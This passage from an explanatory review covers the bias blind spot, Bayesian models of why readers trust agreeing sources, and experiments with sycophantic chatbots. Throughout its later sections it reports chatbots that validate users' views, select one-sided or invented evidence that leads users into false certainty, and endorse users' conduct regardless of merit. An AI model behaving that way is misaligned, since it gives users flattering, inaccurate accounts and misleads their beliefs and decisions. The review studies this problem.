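| Six tests of decision-making skill | 0.02 to 0.14 (none significant) |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | 0.16 |
| Openness to experience | 0.33 |

Ability gives little protection against the bias blind spot. People who did better on the puzzles had somewhat smaller blind spots, as did people with more education, but those who enjoy hard thinking or are open to new experience had larger ones. Professional training does not remove the effect either. *Biases in ecological research* surveyed scientists and found that they thought their own studies ran a much lower risk of bias than other studies in their field. This gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career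 scientists, though senior scientists may in fact run more careful studies.

Scopelliti and colleagues cite a 2012 study by West and colleagues, who tested people for six cognitive biases and found no sign that those with smaller blind spots showed less of them. The size of someone's blind spot is therefore a poor guide to how biased they are, and when a rater says "I know I can be biased", that is not evidence of better ratings.

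The scale does predict how people respond to correction, though the effects are modest. Scopelliti and colleagues had 178 people estimate the weight of household objects, see another person's estimate and then revise their own. People with small blind spots (one standard deviation below average) moved 22% of the way towards the other estimate, and people with large ones (one standard deviation above) moved 16%.

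In another experiment, 297 people read either an unrelated article or a short lesson on the common error of attributing behaviour to someone's character when the situation explains it. The lesson reduced this error except among those with the largest blind spots. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that believing oneself unbiased is a barrier to training. But the lesson may have had less effect on these people because they had fewer errors to correct. In the regression, each additional point of blind spot went with about 14% fewer errors among people who had not read the lesson.

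### Is it only self-flattery?

People rate themselves above average on many good qualities, including being unbiased, so the blind spot may just be an example of this *better-than-average effect*. The airport survey gives this explanation some support. Across 16 biases, how much less susceptible than others the travellers claimed to be had a correlation of 0.70 with how badly a bias reflects on a person, and 0.42 with how hard it is to notice in oneself. The biases that reflect worst on people also tend to be the hardest to notice, so Pronin and colleagues could not separate the two influences. They conclude that motive and lack of awareness reinforce each other. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross likewise accept that the blind spot may serve people's wish to think well of themselves, but argue that this is not its only source.

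Scopelliti and colleagues found better evidence that self-flattery is not the whole explanation. Blind-spot scores barely correlated with narcissism (0.04) or a sense of superiority (−0.02). They correlated somewhat more with a tendency to claim knowledge, measured partly by whether people said they recognised things that did not exist. The researchers also asked 156 people how they compared with others at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, and hard ones, such as juggling. Someone who merely flatters themselves should claim to be above average at both. People with larger blind spots rated themselves higher on the easy tasks but lower on the hard ones. They seem to have judged from their own experience ("I can't juggle") without considering that most other people can't juggle either. Someone who overlooks other people's position in this way would also trust their own sense of fairness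 without asking how it differs from anyone else's.

The wording of the questions may also create part of the gap. If a survey begins "Psychologists have claimed that people show" a tendency, participants may feel obliged to say that the average person shows it. Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" in their second survey to reduce this pressure. The gap was smaller, but they had also changed the comparison group, so the effect of the wording is unknown. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) lists such conversational processes as a possible cause, alongside introspection and cognitive sophistication. *Bias in bias recognition* asked participants to predict how they or other people would think, feel and act in situations where prior beliefs or social stigma might matter, rather than asking about bias directly. Participants still expected prior beliefs and stigma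 to sway others but not themselves.

Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the basic finding in 2021, and the review *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports it across cultures and in investing, medicine, hiring and law. The main uncertainties are its causes and how much it affects any particular judgement.

### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

If people excuse their own decisions because they remember making them, they should judge the same decisions more strictly when those are attributed to someone or something else. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) tested this in nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first experiment. Participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings, each showing a star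 rating and a host's name that was distinctively African American or white. They then read about research on how a host's race can bias such ratings, looked at a set of ratings and judged on a seven-point scale how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings. Some participants saw their own ratings correctly labelled, some saw their own ratings labelled as another person's or an algorithm's, and some saw the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their choices.

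Participants saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in their own, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in other people's. The pattern recurred for gender, age and attractiveness, and was strongest among people with the largest blind spots. In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge reports that the pattern persisted when participants could earn a cash bonus if their judgement of bias matched that of another person who had seen the same decisions. This kind of bonus can be used for questions about bias because it needs no answer key, but it rewards predicting someone else's opinion rather than being right.

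The participants who saw their own ratings in disguise were also judging conclusions identical to their own, a comparison missing from the Stanford test experiment. If the simplest version of naive realism were right, they would have thought an algorithm that matched their every rating was perfectly fair. They did not, so agreement does not always protect a source from suspicion. But they had help, because the researchers had just named a specific bias and shown them a set of decisions in which to look for it. Someone reading a single agreeable answer from a chatbot has no named bias to look for and no set of decisions to examine.

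In the final experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they thought an algorithm had produced them, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result. The drop in bias matters because people who see more bias in algorithms might simply be too harsh on them.

A developer could apply the idea to annotators by training a small model on one person's choices and then showing that person the model's choices. Even a plain summary of someone's past decisions might help, since a hundred choices can reveal a pattern that no single choice does. But in Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), Morewedge says that self-protective motives still limit what people recognise in summaries of their own decisions. Scopelliti and colleagues mention related research in which critical feedback and training reduced the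 blind spot itself by as much as 39%.

Political slant is a harder case than race or age. Participants who rated Airbnb listings generally accepted that a host's race should not count, so they had reason to correct for it. When a defensible factor, such as a star rating, influenced them, they saw as much of its influence in their own decisions as in an algorithm's. Ruth may see her view of gun control as more like the star rating, because she thinks it is well founded and helps her recognise a good answer. If she were shown that she chose the pro-control reply in 80 of 100 pairs, she could say that those replies were better, and in an ordinary set of pairs she might be right. The Airbnb experiment made that defence harder by varying the hosts' names independently of the listings' merits. A comparable test for annotators would need pairs of replies that argue for opposite sides but match in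 evidence, length and tone, so that quality could not easily explain a consistent preference for one side.

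## Formal models: why agreement raises trust in a source

Research on the bias blind spot suggests that people trust agreeable sources because they overrate their own judgement. Economists have shown that even without this overconfidence, a reader who only wants the truth and reasons correctly from what they know will often trust a source more because it agrees with them.

### Agreement as evidence of quality

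*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models a reader who cannot observe a newspaper's quality and has to infer it from what the newspaper prints. The reader is *Bayesian*, meaning that they raise or lower the probability of each possibility according to how well it predicted what they have seen. If the newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will sensibly conclude that the newspaper is probably unreliable. Poor sources contradict the truth more often than good ones do, so anyone who is fairly sure of the truth should expect poor sources to contradict them more often.

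Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot ten yes-or-no questions. She is 80% sure of her own answer to each, and she is right 80% of the time. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time), and she assumes that its errors are unrelated to hers. A good chatbot will agree with her when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 2%), for a total of 74%. A poor one will agree half the time. Each agreement therefore multiplies her odds that the chatbot is good by 0.74/0.50, or 1.48, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.26/0.50, or 0.52.

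| Agreements in ten questions | Ruth's probability that the chatbot is good |
|---|---|
| 5 (average for a poor chatbot) | 21% |
| 7.4 (average for a good chatbot) | 77% |
| 8 (average for a chatbot that is never wrong) | 86% |
| 10 (a chatbot that always agrees) | 98% |

Ruth trusts the chatbot that always agrees with her the most, even though she has made no mistake in her arithmetic. She would trust a chatbot that was never wrong less, because it would contradict her whenever she was wrong. Her misplaced trust then makes her overconfident in her own answers. If the chatbot that always agrees does so again on an eleventh question, her confidence in her answer should rise from 80% to 97%, although she is still right only 80% of the time.

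Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that the death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper fits this account as well as it fits a taste for agreeable evidence. A study that contradicts something people have good reason to believe is more likely to be a bad one. Martinez and Tenev (2020), in *Optimal Echo Chambers*, extend the argument to questions whose answers lie on a scale, such as the best level for a minimum wage. When some sources are inaccurate enough, reports close to the reader's own estimate are more likely to come from accurate sources. Readers who pay attention mainly to views near their own can then learn more than readers who sample every view. A report near a reader's estimate can even move that estimate further than a more distant one would, because the reader finds it more credible.

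The reader in Martinez and Tenev's model, like Ruth, assumes that a source's errors are unrelated to the reader's own. Martinez and Tenev note that a reader would want to disregard a report if it turned out to draw on the same original source as the reader's own belief. A sycophantic chatbot breaks the assumption more directly, because it takes its answer from the reader.

### A source that copies

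Suppose Ruth also considers a third possibility, that the chatbot repeats her view. She initially gives this a probability of 10%, and gives 45% each to the chatbot being good or poor. A copying chatbot is certain to agree ten times out of ten. A good one has about a 5% chance of doing so (0.74 multiplied by itself ten times), and a poor one about a 0.1% chance. After ten agreements, Ruth should think there is about an 82% chance that the chatbot is copying and an 18% chance that it is good. An eleventh agreement would raise her confidence in her answer only from 80% to 82%.

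After the same ten agreements, one Ruth is almost certain that the chatbot is good, and the other is fairly sure that it is a flatterer. Both reason correctly, but the first never considered that the chatbot might be copying. If people come to trust agreeable chatbots this way, they weigh the evidence correctly but overlook that possibility.

Considering the possibility is not always enough. A chatbot that repeats Ruth's view on 48% of questions and guesses at random on the rest would agree with her 74% of the time, exactly as often as a good chatbot. But it would be right only 64% of the time. Even after a thousand questions, Ruth couldn't tell the two apart by counting agreements.

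*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar problem. An ideal Bayesian user repeatedly tells a chatbot which of two claims seems true, and the chatbot responds with a piece of evidence. On a set fraction of turns, the chatbot is sycophantic and picks whatever evidence, true or invented, will most strengthen the view the user just expressed. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 turns at each fraction and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. When users took the chatbot to be impartial, this happened more often as the fraction increased, reaching half of all conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

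Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was, were misled much less often. But when the chatbot was sycophantic on 10% to 50% of turns, they still did worse than with an impartial one. Above 50%, the sycophancy was easier to detect and they discounted it. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence helped users who suspected nothing. But a chatbot that selected among true facts misled suspicious users more than one that could also make up false claims, probably because selection is harder to detect, even for a perfectly rational user.

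### The incentive to slant, and what weakens it

If readers reward agreement, sources gain by agreeing with them. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a top-quality news outlet always knows the truth, while an ordinary one has evidence that is usually right. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of an answer and the ordinary outlet's evidence is right 90% of the time. The reader expects a top outlet to report that answer 80% of the time, but an honest ordinary outlet would report it only 74% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula implies that the ordinary outlet will misreport about 23% of the findings that contradict the reader, which raises its rate to 80% and lets it pass for a top outlet. This happens even though nobody in the model wants slanted news. When top outlets are very rare, a rule that forced honest reporting could make ordinary outlets better off and readers no worse off.

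An outlet has less incentive to slant its reports if readers may later learn the truth elsewhere, because an error would then show that the outlet is not top-quality. The more likely the truth is to come out, the less the outlet slants, and above a certain likelihood it reports honestly. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather and sports forecasts, and more in coverage of foreign wars, tax policy or the evidence on global warming. They find that weather forecasts show only minor bias and that local sports columnists do not excessively favour the home team in their predictions. These findings fit the model, though weather and sport differ from politics in other ways.

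Independent evidence would also help Ruth with the chatbot that copies her on 48% of questions, since she would soon learn from an answer key that it is right 64% of the time, not 90%. Users often get such evidence when they ask for computer code, because they can run it, but seldom when they ask whether a gun law is wise. If the model applies to chatbots, training on users' approval should produce more slant on political questions than on ones that users can check. An annotator who must choose between two replies immediately may get no such evidence on either kind of question.

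### How small biases become large differences in trust

Ruth's errors in the example had no political pattern. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, study readers whose reasoning leans slightly to one side but who are certain that it doesn't, an assumption they base partly on the bias blind spot research. These readers never learn the truth directly. They judge each source by how well its reports match their own conclusions over many issues. In the simplest version of the model, a reader's trust in a source settles at

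*trust = α + bβ/a*

where *α* is the source's accuracy, *β* is its bias, *a* is the accuracy of the reader's own reasoning and *b* is the bias of that reasoning. These are correlations, with the truth in the case of accuracy and with one side's position in the case of bias. An unbiased reader (*b* = 0) trusts every source exactly as much as it deserves. For a biased reader, the error grows as *a* shrinks. Someone whose own reasoning is mostly noise expects even an excellent source to match it only slightly better than chance, so a little extra agreement looks like strong evidence of accuracy.

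If Ruth has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1 towards gun control, she would see three sources as follows. Positive bias means a lean towards gun control.

| Source | True accuracy | Ruth's trust | True bias | Bias Ruth perceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards gun control | 0.40 | 0.65 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Leans against gun control | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.50 | −0.66 |

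Ruth trusts a source on her own side more than a neutral source that is much more accurate. The last column also reproduces both hostile media effects. Like the partisans in Vallone and colleagues' explanation, Ruth believes the truth usually lies on her side, so even a neutral source seems to lean against her. The more accurate the neutral source is, the more biased it seems to her. If its accuracy rose to 0.80, its perceived bias would grow to −0.46.

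Gentzkow and colleagues show that reading more widely can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or increase it. Suppose there are three highly informative sources, one neutral and one on each side. Readers with a very small bias who can follow only one source will all choose the neutral one. If they can see all three, readers on each side will combine them in whatever proportions best fit their own reasoning, and the two sides will disagree more. More strongly biased readers who can follow only one source will choose their own side's, so seeing all three brings them closer together.

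The model also complicates the case for competition. Gentzkow and Shapiro expected rival outlets to reduce slant by exposing each other's errors, and found that television coverage of the 2000 US presidential election was more even-handed in more competitive markets. In the later model, a single outlet stays neutral to keep the trust of both sides, but free entry brings in partisan outlets that their own sides trust completely. Which result applies to chatbots depends on whether users judge competing systems against the facts or against their own opinions.

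Readers may also misjudge the sources they know best. *Learning News Bias* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) describes a Republican who underestimates his own conservative bias and that of Fox News, and thinks CNN is further left than it is. He judges unfamiliar sources against his own views, Fox News and CNN, so he places every new source too far to the left by the same amount. The size of this error depends on how badly he misjudges these three reference points and how precise they are, but not on the new source. Making a new chatbot more precise would therefore not change how far such a reader misjudges its slant.

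### Tests on people

The models show that sensible people could come to trust agreeable sources too much. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested part of this account with a nonpolitical puzzle. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a typical wrong guess might be "each number goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then saw another sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

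| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, with no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% found the rule.

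Every sequence obeyed the rule, so the chatbots misled people only through their choice of examples. The default chatbot's results resembled those of the chatbot instructed to confirm guesses. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that people can be misled this way without any wishful thinking. If users believe the examples are a fair sample, but the chatbot has picked them to fit the users' guesses, each user becomes surer of their own guess while users as a group get no closer to the truth.

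The large fall in confidence in the random group was mostly appropriate, since most of its members were wrong. The exact size of the fall is less certain because 16% of that group left without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses were confirmed. The experiment measured confidence in an answer and did not ask participants whether they thought the chatbot was biased.

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested trust more directly and gave people independent evidence that should correct misplaced trust. American participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and gave their opinions on political statements. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four advisers, who were really computer programs. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. One adviser in each pair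 was right about 80% of the shapes, and the other about 50%, no better than chance. Participants learned after every shape whether the adviser had been right. They then chose which advisers to consult about new shapes, knowing they could earn a bonus for good performance.

| Adviser | Competence rating (0–100), first / second experiment | Share of choices, first / second experiment |
|---|---|---|
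| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% |
| Opposed, 80% accurate | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% |

In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded adviser who guessed as more competent at shapes than the accurate adviser who disagreed with them about politics. They also consulted the like-minded guesser more often, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment (97 participants), not the second (101). To be included, participants first had to pass a test of whether they had noticed which advisers shared their views. More than a third of those who started did not pass, so the results may overstate the effect among people who pay less attention to an adviser's politics.

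These ratings are hard to defend as rational. Participants saw each adviser judge 20 shapes. If an adviser gets 16 right, the odds that the adviser is 80% accurate rather than guessing rise about 47-fold, and getting only 10 right lowers them about 87-fold. Political agreement would have to be an extraordinarily good sign of skill with shapes to outweigh that. Marks and colleagues attribute the result to the *halo effect*, in which a good opinion of someone in one area spreads to others. Whatever the cause, the result limits what feedback can do, because evidence of the truth pushes a source to be accurate only if readers use that evidence to judge it.

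### Rational or motivated?

A halo effect need not come from a motive, and participants may simply have remembered the shape results badly. On a *motivated* account, people trust agreeable sources because they want their own views to be true. This account and the rational one usually predict the same behaviour in everyday life, because people tend to already believe the claims they want to be true. The two accounts make different predictions in at least three situations.

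| Situation | Rational account | Motivated account |
|---|---|---|
| A message is welcome but carries no information about its source | Trust does not change | Trust rises |
| The reader has an opinion but does not care which answer is true | Agreement raises trust | Agreement has little effect |
| The reader knows that the source is copying | Agreement no longer raises trust | Agreement may still raise trust |

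Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, created the first situation with about 1,000 Americans. Participants answered factual questions on politically charged topics, such as whether a gun reform had reduced homicides. Each answer was a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true number was higher, or lower, than theirs. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants judged which. Since they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, neither message gave them a reason to trust or distrust the source. Yet they thought messages favouring their party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages against it. A repeat with new participants a year later confirmed the result.

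Thaler's result shows that motive has a moderate effect. If Ruth reasoned purely rationally, her trust in the chatbot would be 60% after one agreement and 34% after one disagreement, a gap of about 25 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that ordinary inference can easily produce a larger gap than the one Thaler attributes to motive.

The number puzzle resembles the second situation. People grew more confident in guesses they had no political reason to favour, as the rational account predicts, though they may still have wanted to be right. For the third situation, Chandra and colleagues cite several studies of people who noticed a chatbot being sycophantic. Some became sceptical, as a rational reader should. Others accepted the behaviour or even liked it, and one described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". That reaction is hard to explain if users want only accurate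 information from a chatbot.

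## Experiments with chatbots that agree or disagree

Researchers can make a chatbot support or challenge whatever view a participant holds just by changing its instructions, and then ask what the participant thinks of the chatbot. A newspaper prints the same article for everyone, so researchers comparing friendly with hostile coverage must find articles that lean each way.

### Political conversations

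Rathje and colleagues report the most direct test of perceived bias, three experiments with 3,285 people, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate and affirm one group's views on gun control, and to question a second group's views and open them to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, three new topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare) and GPT-5. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people.

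Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A left-leaning model can't explain this difference, because both kinds of chatbot argued for both political sides. The samples were fairly evenly split between Democrats and Republicans, and a chatbot arguing for stricter gun laws would have agreed with supporters and challenged opponents. The main differences between the conditions were whether the chatbot took the participant's side and how it treated the participant.

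The researchers had told one chatbot to agree with participants and the other to challenge them. Since both had instructions to take a side, participants may have been right to call the challenging chatbot biased, but they were more clearly mistaken when they called the agreeing one unbiased.

We can use the formula from the news experiments, *perceived slant = s − k·r*, to help us see what a comparison like this can establish. Ruth's position is +8, as before. Suppose she talks to an agreeing chatbot with a slant of +4, a balanced one with a slant of 0, and a challenging one with a slant of −4. The table gives the amount of bias she would see in each, ignoring its direction.

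| Pull of Ruth's own view (*k*) | Agreeing chatbot | Balanced chatbot | Challenging chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

With no pull, Ruth sees equal bias in the agreeing and challenging chatbots, so even a weak pull creates a gap between them. She needs a stronger pull, above 0.25 in this example, to see less bias in the agreeing chatbot than in the balanced one. An experiment without a balanced chatbot can therefore show that people are lenient towards agreeable answers, but not that they would call a slanted answer fairer than a balanced one, which is the more serious error for an annotator choosing between the two. In Rathje and colleagues' work, the chatbot without instructions comes closest to a balanced one, though it may have had its own slant.

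### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeing chatbot usually both supplies facts that support the user's view and tells the user that the view is a good one. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the two by having some agreeing and challenging chatbots provide facts and others only validate or disagree.

According to Iyer's (2025) summary in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, when the chatbots gave facts, participants ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking to the agreeing one than after talking to the challenging one. When the chatbots gave no facts, there was no such difference. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

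The chatbots thus changed people's attitudes mainly through their one-sided selection of facts. Participants were poor at recognising this bias when it favoured their own views, even though it affected their beliefs. If a developer removed the flattery but kept the one-sided facts, people would enjoy the chatbot less, but it would influence their politics about as much.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) also varied information and tone separately. Participants searched for information on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The results favoured or opposed the system, and the tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, while the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. Most people know little about ranked-choice voting, so few participants can have had firm views beforehand.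 One-sided information can therefore influence people who have no existing opinion.

The changes in the political experiments were modest. According to Iyer, agreeing chatbots raised the extremity of attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, and challenging chatbots lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

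Surprisingly, participants called the challenging chatbots highly biased, yet moved in the direction the chatbots argued for. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found something similar with chatbots whose slant did not depend on the user. Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model about political topics, and they tended to move towards the model's slant even when it opposed their party's usual position. However, Republicans who talked with the conservative model did not differ significantly from those who talked with the neutral one, probably because they already agreed with the conservative model. Some participants argued with a model that contradicted them, while others treated models that agreed with them as allies.

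Ratings of perceived bias are therefore a poor measure of a chatbot's influence. People can be persuaded by a chatbot they distrust, and if they complain only about chatbots that challenge them, they will overlook the influence of those that agree with them.

### Advice about personal conflicts

People may expect a political opponent to be unfair, but they have more reason to want an outside view when they ask whether they have treated a friend badly. Cheng and colleagues, whose measurements of 11 models appeared earlier, studied personal cases like this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

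In the first two experiments, studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from posts on an advice forum. The forum's users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either defended their conduct or agreed with the forum. In study 3, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

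Participants who received the affirming reply rated it higher on every measure. The table shows its advantage in points, estimated by regression. Participants rated quality and willingness to return on scales from 1 to 7, and trust on scales from 0 to 7.

| Advantage of the affirming reply | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
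| Trust in the adviser's integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to return with similar questions | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

In studies 2a and 2b, participants gave lower integrity ratings to an adviser that had told them what most outside judges believed. The integrity scale included items on whether the adviser was truthful and genuine.

It is harder to say how much of each advantage is a reward for agreement, because the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. They left it out because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. For example, if a chatbot helps someone word a message ending a friendship without commenting on the decision, the user may assume it approves.

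Even trained annotators who had no stake in the users' conflicts and were applying a definition could not reliably tell neutral replies from implicitly affirming ones. In the earlier preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues describe how two annotators sorted replies into four classes: rejecting the user's action, openly affirming it, implicitly affirming it, or neutral. They agreed on only 49% of the replies, and most of their disagreements were over whether a reply was neutral or implicitly affirming. When they only had to separate rejection from open affirmation, they agreed on 84%.

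Without a neutral condition, the gap in ratings combines a reward for taking the user's side with a penalty for condemning the user. The penalty may have been large in study 3, where the disagreeing chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever had happened. The researchers had deliberately chosen types of conflict in which either party might have a reasonable case, so participants who distrusted this chatbot may have been right to do so.

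The affirming chatbot was the more realistic of the two. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversation histories to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, they endorsed the users' actions at rates much closer to the affirming chatbot's than to the other's.

### Who looks objective?

In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from another person and the rest that it came from an AI system, although AI wrote all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the same text as higher in quality, but an affirming reply strengthened their belief that they were in the right by about as much whether they thought it came from a person or from AI.

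The researchers also asked how objective the adviser seemed. Among participants who saw the adviser as more objective, the affirming reply had a larger effect on their belief that they were right and on their unwillingness to make amends. People may give more weight to support from a source they consider impartial. But the researchers did not randomly assign these perceptions, so some participants may instead have called the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them, as naive realism would predict.

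The published article reports that participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label such descriptions in participants' written reflections on the AI. Participants described the AI as objective or unbiased in 7% of reflections on the affirming AI and 8% of those on the disapproving AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

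These figures seem to conflict with the political experiments, where participants saw far more bias in chatbots that challenged them, but the measures differ. Rathje and colleagues asked participants to judge bias, whereas the reflections captured only people who happened to mention objectivity, so they don't show how many of the others thought the AI was biased against them. Under the labelling instructions, praise for "not simply siding with the user" also counted, and a disapproving chatbot can receive such praise much more easily than an affirming one.

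If people could recognise undeserved approval, they should have made fewer comments of this kind about the affirming AI, but the percentages were equal.

### Disagreement or tone?

Naveed and Fain tested a less hostile alternative to the default chatbot. They instructed this "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, point out problems in the user's reasoning, hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and remain respectful. Two other versions were more sycophantic than the default. The softer one supported the user but could raise gentle concerns, and the stronger one put agreement ahead of the facts.

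Each of the 200 participants talked with one version of the chatbot about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

| Measure | Objective version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.66 | 4.47 (strongly sycophantic) |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 (default) |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 (default) |

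After statistical adjustment, the objective version scored 0.78 points below the default on respect, 0.64 below on satisfaction and 0.52 below on trust. The participants discussed policies that have no agreed answer, so they were not choosing wrong answers over right ones. The objective version's higher accuracy under pressure (82%, against 60% for the default) came from the separate test of factual questions described earlier. The instructions that made the model more reliable on those questions also made it less popular in policy discussions.

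Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the chatbot's manner. Their other tests measured how much its manner changed. In replies to personal questions and statements, the objective version validated the user 50% of the time, compared with 78% for the default, and used indirect language 54% of the time, compared with 81%.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If bluntness caused the low ratings, developers could train models to disagree more tactfully, and raters would penalise independent judgement less. If people dislike disagreement itself, tact would help only a little. Raters would still tend to score even the most polite reply that contradicted Ruth below one that supported her, so a model trained on their ratings would still learn to agree.

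Study 2a by Cheng and colleagues gives some reason to think that tone isn't the whole explanation. They wrote both the affirming and the disapproving replies in a plain, machine-like style and in a warm, informal one. The warmer style did not significantly change participants' ratings of quality or their willingness to return, and affirming replies still scored higher on both measures. However, a friendly manner is not the same as tactful disagreement, and every disapproving reply told participants that they were in the wrong.

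Style did affect one measure, trust in the adviser's integrity. Affirming replies raised it by 0.61 points in the plain style but by almost nothing in the warm style. The estimate is imprecise, but Sun and Wang (2025) found a similar pattern in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, an experiment with 224 people that varied a chatbot's friendliness and its tendency to adopt the user's opinions. Adopting the user's opinions made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic, which lowered trust, but made a less friendly one seem more genuine.

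People therefore do not accept every kind of agreement. When a chatbot praises users as well as agreeing with them, it can seem to be trying to please them. This gives users a reason to be suspicious, which the Bayesian reader in the formal models also needs. When the chatbot agrees in a plain tone, users have no such reason and may take its agreement for an independent opinion. A developer that trained a model to stop gushing, but not to stop agreeing, could make its sycophancy harder to detect.

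### How much agreement do people want?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that users' approval may level off as a chatbot becomes more sycophantic. If so, developers that train on ratings would not always have an incentive to make their chatbots more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the default version of a chatbot and two more sycophantic versions. Participants discussing policy rated the strongly sycophantic version about as highly as the default, although only 8.7% of its answers were correct by the end of the test under pressure.

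Users may have rated the extremely sycophantic chatbot nearly the same as the default because they don't want more agreement than the default already provides. Or the scales may have had too little room to show a difference, since the default already averaged above 4 out of 5 on satisfaction and trust. In either case, ratings this similar would give a developer little warning that a model was becoming more sycophantic.

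*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 decisions, some with the help of an ordinary chatbot and some with a more sycophantic version. Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version, but the ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic. In its responses to 60 standard opening messages, it gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it in 24 of the 30 decisions, and more against it in two. It flattered the user in 29 and criticised the user in none.

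On average, the advice also narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had started on opposite sides of a decision. The gap would have grown if agreeable advice had pushed each side further in its own direction. A chatbot that mostly supports the user can still mention an objection the user had not considered, and one new objection may influence the user more than several familiar arguments.

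This result limits how far the findings on political attitudes apply to everyday use. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the chatbots that made attitudes more extreme had been instructed to agree, while ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect. The evidence that people misjudge agreeable chatbots doesn't depend on whether those chatbots made their attitudes more extreme.

### Do users notice agreement?

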